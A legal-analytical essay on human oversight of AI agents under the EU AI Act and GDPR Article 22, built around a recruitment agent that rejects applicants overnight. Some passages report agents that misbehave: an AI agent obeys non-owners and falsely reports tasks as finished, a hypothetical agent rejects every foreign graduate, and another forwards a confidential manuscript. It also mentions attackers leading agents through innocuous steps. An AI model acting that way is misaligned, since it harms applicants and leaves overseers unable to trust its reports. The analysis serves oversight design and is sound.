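Later review can reveal patterns that are hard to see when approving decisions one at a time. A recruiter who sees one rejected foreign graduate at a time may find every rejection defensible, and notice the pattern only when she sees the whole night's decisions together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and does not restrict it to real-time intervention. It describes three layers: a real-time layer, in which someone corrects single outputs;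 a systemic layer, in which people study results over days or weeks and then retrain the system or change how an organisation uses it; and a compliance layer, which enforces legal and contractual duties. But the paper argues for at least these three layers together. The systemic layer also aims to prevent future harm, so it would help next week's applicants more than those screened last night.

Public bodies have so far accepted review after the fact as a form of oversight while preferring earlier control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) includes audits after a decision among the stages at which human judgement can help, but describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. The document expressly offers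 no legal interpretation, so this is a view about what works in practice.

Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA (2025), addresses the legal question more directly in a non-binding guide to Article 14. The guide recognises a level of autonomy at which the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the action later. It does not particularly recommend that level for high-risk uses, because the effects on fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In its example of a system that proposes financial aid for families, an official validates each amount before the authority grants it. An employer could cite the guide to show that later review is a recognised form of oversight, but would have to explain why it chose that form despite the agency's reservations.

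### Being able to override without being present

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that Article 14 sets a capability standard, which requires a person who is able to override the system but does not require that person to be present. If that is right, no one has to be on duty at 02:00. The paper compares the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, under which adding a person who cannot overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class. By the same logic, a recruiter who can reinstate candidates at 09:00 provides more oversight than a night clerk who can only watch.

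The argument is incomplete because it doesn't settle when the person must be able to override a decision. A recruiter who first sees a decision after it has become final can no longer override it. The word "able" therefore means that the person doesn't have to watch the system constantly, but they must still have a chance to step in before a decision becomes final.

The paper's mathematics assumes this reading of Article 14 without trying to prove it. It addresses a practical problem. A client cannot tell from the output whether a capable human stands behind it, and human skill fades when the system rarely needs correcting. A supplier can make its claim to have such a human credible by promising to pay if the work fails. If the work is worth v and the client can prove a failure with probability θ, the promised payment must be at least v/θ to compensate the client fully on average. The paper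 sets θ = θ₀(1 − ξκ), where θ₀ is the basic chance of proving a failure, ξ measures how far the checker and the AI rely on the same underlying model, and κ is the share of errors they have in common. For instance, if θ₀ is 0.8 and ξκ is 0.25, θ is 0.6 and the promised payment must be at least about 1.67 times the value of the work.

Courts that enforce only compensation for actual loss will not enforce a promise this large. They might go further if they recognised a legitimate interest in keeping a capable human available. In the model, however, that interest becomes visible only once such promises already distinguish good suppliers from bad ones. Strict courts and a market without credible promises can therefore sustain each other, which is one of the fixed points in the title. The paper calibrates its values from legal sources instead of estimating them from data, and it identifies no court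 that has recognised the interest. The software company's contractual promise of a capable reviewer is thus weak evidence that one exists.

### A test for the morning review

No court or authority has adopted a test for when review after the fact is enough. Wojdyło's distinction between reversible and irreversible outputs, together with the residual-risk approach, suggests one with four questions:

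1. Whom does the action affect, and what do they stand to lose?
2. Can someone undo its effects, fully or in part?
3. How long does that remain possible, and will the review reliably finish in time?
4. What risk to health, safety or fundamental rights remains if the review goes as planned?

Review after the fact is enough if the remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the provider or the employer must have a person decide earlier, at least for the action that causes the problem.

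Suppose 45 of the 320 rejected applicants hold foreign degrees, and the employer has 20 interview places. The agent sends only rejections on the first night. At 09:00 the vacancy is still open, and nobody will allocate the interview places before Friday. The recruiter notices that the agent has rejected every applicant with a foreign degree. She pauses the agent, tells the 45 applicants that their applications are open again, and has a colleague assess them by the same criteria as everyone else.

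The stakes are high because the rejections affected people's access to work and the pattern may amount to discrimination. She cannot recall the e-mails, but she can withdraw the decisions they announced. She has until Friday, and the review takes a morning. The remaining harms are several hours of needless disappointment, perhaps the loss of a candidate who has accepted another job in the meantime, and any wrong rejections she misses.

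That last risk depends on how many rejections she reads. If she checks a random 32 of the 320, she has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one of the 45 foreign graduates, and will see four or five on average. Isolated mistakes are much easier to miss. If the agent has also misread five unrelated CVs, there is about a 59% chance that the same sample will contain none of them. These figures assume that she recognises every error she sees. Reviewing only contested rejections would be worse, because applicants who do not know why the agent rejected them have little reason to complain. On this first night, review is a defensible form of oversight if the recruiter reads all the rejections, or combines a large sample with figures for each group of applicants.

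On the second night the agent sends 20 interview invitations along with the rejections, and by 08:30 all 20 candidates have accepted. The interview panel meets only once. At 09:00 the recruiter finds the same pattern, just as quickly, but she has no interview places left to offer the 45. She could cancel interviews to make room, but that would harm candidates who have done nothing wrong. An apology or a payment would not restore the chance of getting the job. Their situation is now close to that of the student whom the software removed from the exam. The remaining risk is that people lose a job opportunity on a discriminatory ground, which is hard to call acceptable, so review alone fails the test. If the panel could add an afternoon of interviews, the result would be closer to the first night's.

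The delay was seven hours both times. The rejections became final on the second night because the agent gave away the places, so the employer could fix most of the problem by requiring approval for the 20 invitations. It could still let the agent send the 320 rejections overnight and review them in the morning, before anyone gives away the places.

The test is also hard to apply to the software company, because Article 14 governs the product's design and the product is the same on both nights. When the company sells the agent, it cannot know how each employer will schedule interviews. It would have to design for the less favourable case, for example by having the agent hold invitations until someone has completed the review, or state in its instructions that unattended use requires an open vacancy. The dispute about Article 26 described above includes whether the employer must follow such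 an instruction.

### What the record has to show

An employer that relies on morning review will have to prove that the review could have worked, and an ordinary log may not be enough. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) explains when a record can support a yes-or-no finding about particular events, such as whether a human was able to intervene. The record must classify the events in legally relevant terms. It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as who held authority at the time and how long that person had to act. A record that does neither can raise suspicion but cannot establish the finding.

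A log entry might show that the agent sent a rejection to applicant 217 at 02:00:14 and that its permissions allowed this. The entry would look the same whether a recruiter with a stop button was on duty or the building was empty, so nobody can tell from it whether oversight was possible. Protecting the log against tampering does not help, because that proves only that nobody altered the entry afterwards. Janssen also predicts that collecting more entries of the same kind will add less and less. On its face, Article 12 does not require information showing whether oversight was possible. A provider may therefore comply with the logging duty and still have no record that supports a finding of effective oversight under Article 14.

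A better record does not necessarily favour the employer. If it includes authority and time to intervene, it will show that nobody could have stopped the rejections at 02:00. An employer that defends later review has to establish a different fact, namely that someone with authority could reverse each rejection while this still made a difference. If Janssen's reasoning extends to that question, the record would need to include at least:

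- the rejection, marked as a decision about a job applicant, with the data and criteria behind it
- the person who had authority to reverse it, and the time from which she could do so
- the time until which an interview place remained open
- the time and result of the review, linked to the original rejection

AESIA similarly recommends recording both the system's action and the action the responsible person finally took. Nannini and colleagues would also record the notice this person received and her reasons for the decision.

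Janssen presents his criterion as necessary but not sufficient. A record can meet it and still be false or incomplete, or document a review by someone who did not understand the decisions. He also excludes fairness and non-discrimination, because they are properties of many decisions rather than facts about particular events. Even with a perfect record of each of the 45 rejections, the recruiter could not establish that the agent treats foreign graduates unfairly without comparing them with similarly qualified applicants. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer factual questions about particular events using a plain log, one that adds relations, or one that also classifies events in legal terms. He reports no results yet, so only argument supports the criterion so far.

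### Whether proportionality can remove the power to stop

Supporters of live intervention have a good reply to the argument from proportionality. A provider can adjust how it supplies the abilities listed in paragraph 4, but leaving out the stop function removes one of them. Wojdyło largely agrees, although he accepts later review in other respects. He warns against using the word "appropriate" to excuse a missing measure, and he thinks providers should adapt their systems to the Act even if this makes them slower. He does not think proportionality allows a provider to remove real human oversight, the ability to halt the system, or the possibility of preventing or reversing its harmful effects. AESIA likewise expects a mechanism for immediate deactivation at every level of autonomy.

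The literal wording is slightly more flexible, because the qualifying words in paragraph 4 also apply to the stop function. A provider might rely on them where any interruption would be more dangerous than letting the system continue. The maker of a recruitment agent cannot make that argument, because pausing rejections does almost no harm. The reading that accepts review after the fact is therefore weak if it means that this agent does not need a stop function.

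A provider can build in a stop function, while proportionality determines how quickly someone must be available to use it. After the first night, a recruiter who arrives at 09:00 can reinstate the candidates and halt the agent before its next run. After the second, the agent has already harmed people by the time she arrives, and stopping it then does not help them.

Supporters of live intervention can still object that paragraph 1 requires *effective* oversight during use, and that nobody oversees the first run while it is happening. The answer depends on whether "effective" means controlling each step or, as the aim in paragraph 2 suggests, reducing harm. But a defence based on reducing harm depends on the employer knowing which actions it can still undo in the morning. The employer has to sort them before the run begins, because nobody will be there at 02:00.

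## The case for setting an agent's limits in advance and reviewing the results

An employer that sorts the agent's actions before the run has already exercised some control by the time the agent starts work. Supporters of a third view consider this advance work central to human oversight. They think neither watching the agent at 02:00 nor reading its log at 09:00 gives the recruiter enough control, so the choice between the two should not be the only question.

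Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) set out the fullest version of this approach in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They propose that a person write down the agent's limits, including when it must call a human, and revise them after studying what the agent did. People still intervene live and review the results later, but the limits determine when they intervene and what they look for in the review.

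### A secretary that turns students away

In one example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her professional correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, and schedules or declines meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, she would lose the time the agent was supposed to save her. If she looked only at overall patterns, she would discover some harms after they had built up.

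Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a reasonable reason: the slot is taken, the person is a stranger, or the topic is marginal. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already booked the time, so most of the refusals go to them. Their supervisor would object to this pattern, but no single refusal would have alerted her. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people who each had some reason to see it, and by the time she notices, the confidential work has circulated widely.

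She could choose an option between these extremes, such as approving only the refusals that affect students. But she would first have to decide that students need this protection, and that decision is itself an advance limit. Live intervention also depends on a prior decision. A night-shift recruiter will halt the agent for rejecting foreign graduates only if she already thinks a foreign degree is no reason to reject anyone.

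The engineering paper *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) similarly argues that sending every action to a human for prior approval satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. A large group of agents produces more requests than people can examine, and an agent may already have broken a rule before it reaches the action that needs approval. An attacker can also lead the agent to that action through steps that each look harmless. It is doubtful that prior approval of every action satisfies even the letter of Article 14 in these conditions, since paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*.

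### What the person writes down

Baum and colleagues call the written limits a "normative agenda". It has four kinds of content, which for the recruitment agent might look like this:

- **Purposes:** find suitable candidates for interview, and put a fair shortlist before a fast one.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** the agent may reject applicants who lack the required licence, but may not send invitations.
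- **Considerations:** a foreign degree counts as much as an equivalent domestic one. Such values guide the agent where no specific rule settles the case.
- **Escalation triggers:** the agent must hand over to a person if it is very uncertain, meets an unfamiliar situation, faces high stakes, or shows a worrying pattern across many decisions.

Supporters of setting limits in advance do not ask for a complete list, which nobody could write. A human secretary learns much of what matters on the job and by talking to her manager, who can ask whether she has understood. The person in charge of an agent cannot count on it to learn this way and so has to spell out more. Many entries on the list also have exceptions. For example, a research leader's agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not a request from a journalist who is also an old collaborator.

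An agent may not follow written limits unless something enforces them. Developers can train the underlying model to respond to the limits, build checks into the agent's software, or restrict the agent from outside. Kaptein and colleagues propose an external "policy engine" that checks each proposed action before it happens, taking into account what the agent has already done. Reading an applicant's medical information may be harmless if the agent then books an accessible interview room, but not if it then rejects the applicant. A simple list of permissions cannot distinguish the two cases, because it allows each step separately.

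In their model, each rule *j* returns a number π<sub>j</sub> between 0 and 1, the probability that the proposed action violates it. The engine combines these into v = 1 − ∏(1 − π<sub>j</sub>), the probability of at least one violation if the rules are independent. If three rules return 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, v is about 0.5, so the engine might pause the action although no single rule returned a high probability. The numbers are not yet reliable as probabilities, because nobody has enough labelled data to calibrate them. The paper reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine. Their main distinction, between checks that can prevent an action beforehand and log reviews that can only detect it afterward, doesn't depend on the numbers.

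Escalation triggers need similar care. Suppose the recruitment agent must stop and call someone if it rejects each of the first 14 foreign graduates it considers. It rejects 80% of all applicants, so an agent that ignored where people studied would set off this alarm about 4% of the time (0.8<sup>14</sup>). If the 45 foreign graduates are spread evenly among the 400 applicants, a biased agent that rejected all of them would stop after about 122 applications, with 31 foreign graduates still to come. Waiting for 21 rejections in a row would cut false alarms to under 1%, but the agent would stop only after about 183 applications. In both cases, the earlier rejections would already have gone out unless the agent was holding them.

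The trigger also has to reach someone. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building legal rules into agent software, translates Article 14 into a rule that gives a person 600 seconds to respond and refuses the action if nobody does. With nobody on call at 02:00, the e-mails would stay unsent until morning, as they would under prior approval. If the software instead went ahead when nobody answered, the trigger would only delay the e-mails by ten minutes, to 02:10.

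A trigger can also be based on a known weakness of the system. Gaube and colleagues describe hiring software that transcribes recorded video interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A tool warns the hiring manager about bad audio or a high rate of transcription errors, so she can disregard the score and assess the applicant herself. They still list the risk that she misses unsuitable scores because she has many applicants and little time.

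### How inspection changes the next round

Baum and colleagues describe a repeated cycle of specification, runtime and inspection. The person writes an agenda, the agent works within it, and the person then checks the results against the agenda and revises it. The cycle can run at several speeds. A recruiter might answer a query during the night, review the run each morning and study rejection rates monthly. A new kind of vacancy might require her to rethink the whole agenda.

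Reviewing the results can reveal a value that the person held but never wrote down, as when the research leader sees how many students the agent has turned away. It can also show choices that the agenda didn't settle. The agent may have had to weigh long experience against a recent qualification, and the recruiter may find that she disagrees with its choice or isn't sure herself. Review also lets other people object, including rejected applicants, whose idea of a fair criterion may differ from the employer's.

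The recruiter who finds the 45 rejections at 09:00 would therefore reopen them and also add a rule on foreign degrees and a trigger for lopsided rejection rates. The following night, she would check that the agent responds to both.

This cycle protects later applicants better than the first ones, who are harmed by whatever the employer failed to anticipate. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda in simulations or a sandbox before using it on real cases. A recruiter could run the agent on old applications whose outcomes she knows, which would probably expose a blanket rejection of foreign degrees. Rarer problems would still appear first among real candidates, so the employer must still be able to correct early decisions.

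### The fit with Article 14

Baum and colleagues set three conditions for the agent's software and match them to the abilities that Article 14(4) requires. The first is articulability, which means that the person must be able to express the agenda as reasons that can outweigh one another. The second is inspectability, which means that she must be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda, including patterns across many actions. The third is modifiability, which means that her revisions must reach the agent reliably and soon enough to affect the next round.

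They match inspectability to point (a), on understanding and monitoring the system. This is the most convincing part, because point (a) mentions unexpected performance, which in an agent may show up only across a week of refusals.

Articulability is supposed to help with point (c), on interpreting the output correctly, but the connection is less direct because articulability concerns what the person tells the agent. A recruiter can judge a rejection more easily if she knows which considerations the agent should have applied, but she still needs to know which ones it did apply.

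The mapping assigns points (d) and (e), on overriding outputs and stopping the system, to modifiability together with outside restrictions such as tripwires and handovers to a human. Modifiability contributes little here, because point (d) concerns "any particular situation" and changing the rules for future decisions does not override a rejection already made. The tripwires and handovers contribute most, and they are ways of bringing about live intervention. The mapping leaves out point (b), on automation bias, although a recruiter who trusts her own agenda too much may inspect its results less critically.

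So the mapping supports their modest claim that advance limits are compatible with Article 14. It doesn't show that advance limits could satisfy the article without live intervention.

They divide the work between the employer and the software company. The employer knows the vacancy and its own values, so it would normally write and revise the agenda. They think this could be part of its duties under Article 26 to use the system as instructed and assign competent people to oversee it. The company would have to build an agent that can follow an agenda, keep readable records and accept revisions, and it could also supply a default agenda. The company's duty depends on their premise that live intervention and later review are not effective enough for agents by themselves. The employer's duty is also uncertain, given the dispute described above about whether Article 26 obliges deployers to carry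 out complex oversight measures.

### Whether advance limits are oversight or only design

Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use, but rules written on Monday for a run on Tuesday night look more like part of the system's design. Every design choice restricts what a system does later, so supporters of the third view have to explain how limits set in advance differ from other design choices.

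Baum and Laux's taxonomy of human involvement includes advance limits as a separate mode alongside live intervention and periodic review. Setting limits differs from ordinary design if the person acts on a process that is already live, has a particular deployment in mind, and can revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves. A cap on e-mails per hour that a software company fixes permanently for all customers is therefore design, while a rule about licences that a recruiter reconsiders every morning is involvement in a working system. Setting such a rule falls within "in use" only on the broader reading of that phrase.

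Involvement alone does not amount to human oversight. Baum and Laux leave open whether a person who sets limits in advance meets their definition of an overseer. But someone who writes an agent's agenda and then goes on holiday would not meet it, because she cannot monitor the agent or intervene.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a paper on access controls, reaches a similar conclusion about consent screens. Agreeing once, before the work starts, does not give a person the means to intervene or interrupt. To do either, she must be able to withdraw the agent's permissions during the work, and the software must be able to block the agent's next action.

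Gaube and colleagues also treat advance guardrails as an addition. They think real-time oversight may be infeasible where several agents interact, and that such systems may also need guardrails before deployment. Their paper and the proposal for a normative agenda are not fully independent sources, because Baum, Langer and Laux co-wrote both.

Advance limits therefore don't settle whether reviewing the recruitment agent's decisions afterward is enough, but they let the employer answer that question separately for each kind of action. If a trigger holds a doubtful rejection until a recruiter responds, she acts before it takes effect. If the agent rejects someone within its limits, no one sees the decision until 09:00, and it must still be possible to correct the rejection then.

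### Whether writing the limits makes the employer a provider

An employer that writes detailed limits might change the product so much that the law treats it as the provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, this happens if a deployer makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The employer would then take on the provider's duties. The original supplier would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to share documentation and known failure modes and give technical access.

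*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) gives the Act's definition of a substantial modification, found in Article 3(23). A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could meet this definition.

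Schnurr (2026) gives the most detailed discussion in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. He imagines a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification, unless the original assessment covered these changes. He finds it less clear whether the retailer has done so if it only changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the supplier's settings page, which may change the risks without changing the code.

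An agenda may or may not count as a substantial change to the system. Schnurr lists new system prompts that unlock capabilities, different safety thresholds and altered oversight arrangements among the changes that may affect a system's risks. A recruiter might make two of these changes in one morning by rewriting the agent's instructions and raising the number of rejections that triggers an alarm. Schnurr summarises a rule of thumb from EU product safety guidance, under which a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so requires new protective measures. On that basis, forbidding the agent to send invitations should not count as a substantial change, but allowing it to reject people on new grounds might.

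The technical method should not determine whether a system has been substantially modified. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that deployers could steer a model with prompts instead of retraining it and then argue that they have not substantially modified the system, even if the effect is the same. The definition of substantial modification offers little support for that argument, since it refers to compliance and purpose, not technique.

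The supplier can remove most of the uncertainty. If it builds in the adjustable limits that Nannini and colleagues call for and assesses the agent across their whole range, it will have foreseen any change a recruiter makes within that range. But Schnurr points out that providers choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and so how much reassessment falls on others later. A narrow assessment would discourage the frequent revisions that the cycle of specification and inspection depends on. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). These were still in preparation when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

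Advance limits can reduce legal risk for a general office agent. Schnurr describes an agent with wide access to a company's systems that begins to do high-risk work although nobody deployed it for that purpose. Article 25 fits this case badly because it is written for cases where somebody changed the purpose. An employer is much less likely to face this problem if it bars its office agent from assessing job applicants and enforces the ban by cutting off the agent's access to applications.

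### Whether the documents only look like control

An agenda, a schedule of inspections and a list of revisions would impress an auditor even if nobody had read the agent's decisions. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which they call an illusion of control, but argue that their conditions make it easier to recognise. A real agenda includes reasons as well as a checklist, and a real inspection compares the agent's patterns of action with those reasons. They also hold that the person in charge owes an explanation for harm even if she was not at fault, but concede that none of this prevents the illusion.

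The reply helps an authority that can demand the records and has time to study them, but it does much less for a rejected applicant, who may not know that an agenda exists. Baum and colleagues accept that affected people also need recognised standing to object and the resources to do so, which software cannot supply.

Their idea of responsibility is also hard to apply to an employer, because they develop it for a single person who supervises an agent and expressly leave institutions for later work. It concerns the duty to explain, which they separate from blame and legal liability. In the example, the employer may dictate the hiring criteria, but applicants may look to the recruiter who typed them in for an explanation. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. In their hiring case, they also found that two designated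 overseers might each leave the problem to the other. An agenda should therefore record who wrote each limit and who had the authority to change it.

Baum and colleagues accept that if high-risk agents need advance limits for effective oversight, and current software cannot meet the three conditions, employers should wait to deploy them. They think current agents probably fall short. Their evidence includes a study by Shapira and colleagues, who attacked live agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some reported that they had finished a task when they had not. A recruiter who relies on such an agent's own report at 09:00 could miss the decisions she needs to correct.

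This conclusion is about what employers ought to do, and Baum and colleagues leave open whether deploying such an agent would also breach Article 14, because the proportionality rule in paragraph 3 makes that depend on the case. The answer could differ even within one recruitment process. An ordinary program can check whether an applicant holds a required licence, and a recruiter can verify its results, so the employer need not wait for better agents to automate that step. Deciding which of two differently qualified people deserves an interview requires the agent to weigh reasons, and if nobody can check how it does so, the employer should leave that decision to a person.

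## When a human must take part under data protection law

Data protection law may require an employer to leave a decision to a person even if anyone could check how the agent reached it. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. A person who takes part before a rejection takes effect can keep it from being solely automated, whereas re-examining a rejection at the candidate's request is a safeguard for automated decisions that the law already permits on other grounds. The recruiter who reads the log at 09:00 is well placed to handle such requests. But unless her work also counts as taking part in the decision, the employer needs one of Article 22's three exceptions to let the agent reject anyone overnight.

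### The prohibition, the exceptions and the safeguards

The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that paragraph 1 prohibits, in principle, solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and that the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it. A candidate therefore doesn't have to object first, although the paragraph's wording suggests so by giving people a "right" not to be subject to such decisions.

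Paragraph 2 lifts the prohibition in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller (the organisation that determines why and how to process the data, here the employer).
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on contract or consent must still offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. This intervention comes after the decision, because a person can only contest a decision that has been made. According to the Court, a law that authorises automated decisions must guarantee the same minimum. Paragraph 4 adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin and trade union membership.

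### What counts as taking part

The main official guidance on human involvement is the WP251 guidelines. The Article 29 Working Party, the former body of EU data protection authorities, revised them in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them, but they do not bind courts. The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, quotes the central passage in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*.

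Under the guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Involvement must be more than "just a token gesture" and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A decision is not solely automated if the software only makes a recommendation and a person weighs it with other factors before deciding. Controllers should also record the stage at which a person takes part, but the passage does not require a particular stage.

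AEPD turns this into a checklist covering the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. For example, a prison officer who must carry out a judge's parole decision cannot change that decision or the software's prediction of reoffending behind it, so the officer's presence adds no human involvement. A reviewer of an automated diagnosis needs training in that branch of medicine. Reviewers are less independent if their employer limits how many decisions they may dispute, or has spent so much on the software that nobody wants to question it.

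Capacity includes information, tools and time. A reviewer who must check 100 hundred-page reports a day would have to read about 21 pages a minute, which AEPD considers generally unfeasible. The procedure must also let the reviewer intervene before the controller applies the decision to the individual. AEPD gives the example of a flight, where the decision may take effect before a reviewer can act.

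The recruiter who arrives at 09:00 may have the authority and training to reverse any rejection, but the employer has already applied it by then. If the agent had held the e-mails until she arrived, she could have reviewed the rejections before they took effect, but she might still have lacked the capacity to review them properly. For example, if her manager wanted all 320 rejections sent by 10:00, she would have about 11 seconds for each.

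An outsider cannot easily tell whether a reviewer had real influence. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), describes an EDPS checklist for EU institutions that recommends tracking how often reviewers override the system, how long they take and how many errors they find. A very low override rate may mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers are deferring to it. DLA Piper adds that deference grows if reviewers have to justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it.

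### Reviewers who changed nothing

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these ideas in April 2023, in three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, four drivers had lost their Uber accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases, and the lower court accepted this. The appeal court disagreed, finding that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner assisted the drivers' side.

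The ruling depended on what Uber could prove. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that three of the four drivers succeeded. Uber had not heard their side, and had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023) adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

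Uber's human review fell short because the reviewers lacked influence, not because they acted too late; by the company's account, they acted before the permanent deactivation. The rulings therefore show that early involvement does not always count, but they do not settle whether later review by a competent person can count. They also put the burden of proof on the company. An employer that relies on human involvement would have to show what its recruiter knew and could change in each case, and an ordinary log of the agent's actions would not show this.

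A later Austrian case had the opposite outcome. *Humans in the lead* (Shoosmiths, 2026), a law firm's report for London councils, lists the controls that an Austrian court treated in 2025 as evidence that the processing was not solely automated. Advisers were trained to make their own assessments, routinely scrutinised the results, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people concerned. There was also a right to independent review, and somebody moderated the decisions. Some of these controls operate after a decision, so the court evidently looked at the whole process. But they accompanied routine scrutiny by a person, and nothing in the list suggests that later controls would have been enough without it.

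### When a score is already the decision

A person with full authority over the final step can still intervene too late if an earlier step has already settled the outcome. This was the issue in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sends this score to banks. A lender refused a woman a loan after a negative report, and she asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

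The Court of Justice of the EU held that the score itself was a decision under Article 22, because the bank's action "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The national court had found that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the score already affected the applicant significantly. If the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 although its calculation largely determined the result. The applicant would also be unable to get an explanation, since SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

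The judgment has two limits. A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the national court's description of how lenders used it. The ruling might not cover a score that lenders often disregarded, and the Court did not say what percentage of the time lenders must follow a score for it to count as a decision. The Court's argument about circumvention also concerned three parties: the applicant, the agency and the bank. If one employer both scores applicants and rejects them, the applicant knows whom to ask, and part of that argument no longer applies.

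The Uber and Ola rulings suggest that the principle can also apply within one company. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, in *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*, the decisions that met the legal test included calculating a driver's "fraud probability score" and deactivating an account. The companies produced these scores for their own use. The rulings are national and came eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, so they support this extension but do not settle it.

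### Which step of an agent's work is the decision

The recruitment agent reads a CV, selects facts from it, scores the applicant, compares the score with a cut-off and sends an e-mail. Which of these steps is "the decision" becomes important once the employer involves a person in the process. It does not matter in the original example, because the agent carries out every step alone.

Suppose the agent does everything except send the e-mails. At 09:00 a recruiter reads the applications of the 80 people with the highest scores and clicks "reject all" for the other 320. Although she acts before any candidate hears anything, the 320 rejections are still solely automated under WP251, because she applied the scores without influencing the result. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, the decision would come even earlier, when the agent calculated the scores.

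If she instead reads each of the 320 applications and moves a fair number of people up, the scores no longer determine the outcome, and she makes the decision. The same software and interface can therefore produce automated decisions in one company and human decisions in another.

Binns and Veale had raised related problems with multi-stage processes in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). An employer may involve people properly in decisions about some applicants but automate the outcome for others, and an early automated step may rule out results that a person could otherwise have chosen at the end. An agent makes this harder because it chooses its own steps. For instance, it might leave a foreign degree out of its summary of an application, and a recruiter who saw only the summary would then reject a qualified applicant in good faith. AEPD's criteria cover this case by requiring that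 the reviewer have access to relevant data the system did not take into account. A useful working rule is to check whether a person acted at the last step where someone with that information could still have changed the outcome, because approval at a later step does not make up for the lack of human involvement there.

### Whether later review can ever count as taking part

The structure of Article 22 is the best reason to think that a decision is still solely automated even if a human reviews it afterwards. Paragraph 3 requires an employer that relies on the contract or consent exception in paragraph 2 to offer human intervention after the decision. If that offer turned an automated decision into a human one, every employer that complied would fall outside Article 22 and would never need an exception.

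The wording of paragraph 1 supports this. Whether it applies depends on what the decision was based on, and at 02:00 the rejections were based on automated processing alone. When the recruiter reviews them at 09:00, she either makes a new decision by reinstating a candidate or confirms a rejection that has already affected somebody.

An employer might still reply that its agent's e-mails are provisional. Suppose the 02:00 message told candidates that software had sorted their applications and that a recruiter would decide by noon. Paragraph 1 covers an automated decision only if it has legal or similarly significant effects, so it might not apply to the sorting if nothing significant happened to the candidates before noon. The recruiter's decision would then be the first with such effects, and the recruiter's review of the sorting would be involvement before that decision.

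This defence could work only in narrow circumstances. It fails if the agent gives away the interview places at 08:30, because the other candidates lose their chance at those places before anyone looks at their applications. It would be weak in a driver's case, because the driver loses income as soon as the company blocks the account, even if the block is temporary. It also fails if the recruiter confirms nearly everything, because under the SCHUFA judgment the agent's sorting would then count as the decision. The employer in the original example cannot use this defence because it e-mailed 320 people to say it had rejected them.

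### The 320 rejections under Article 22

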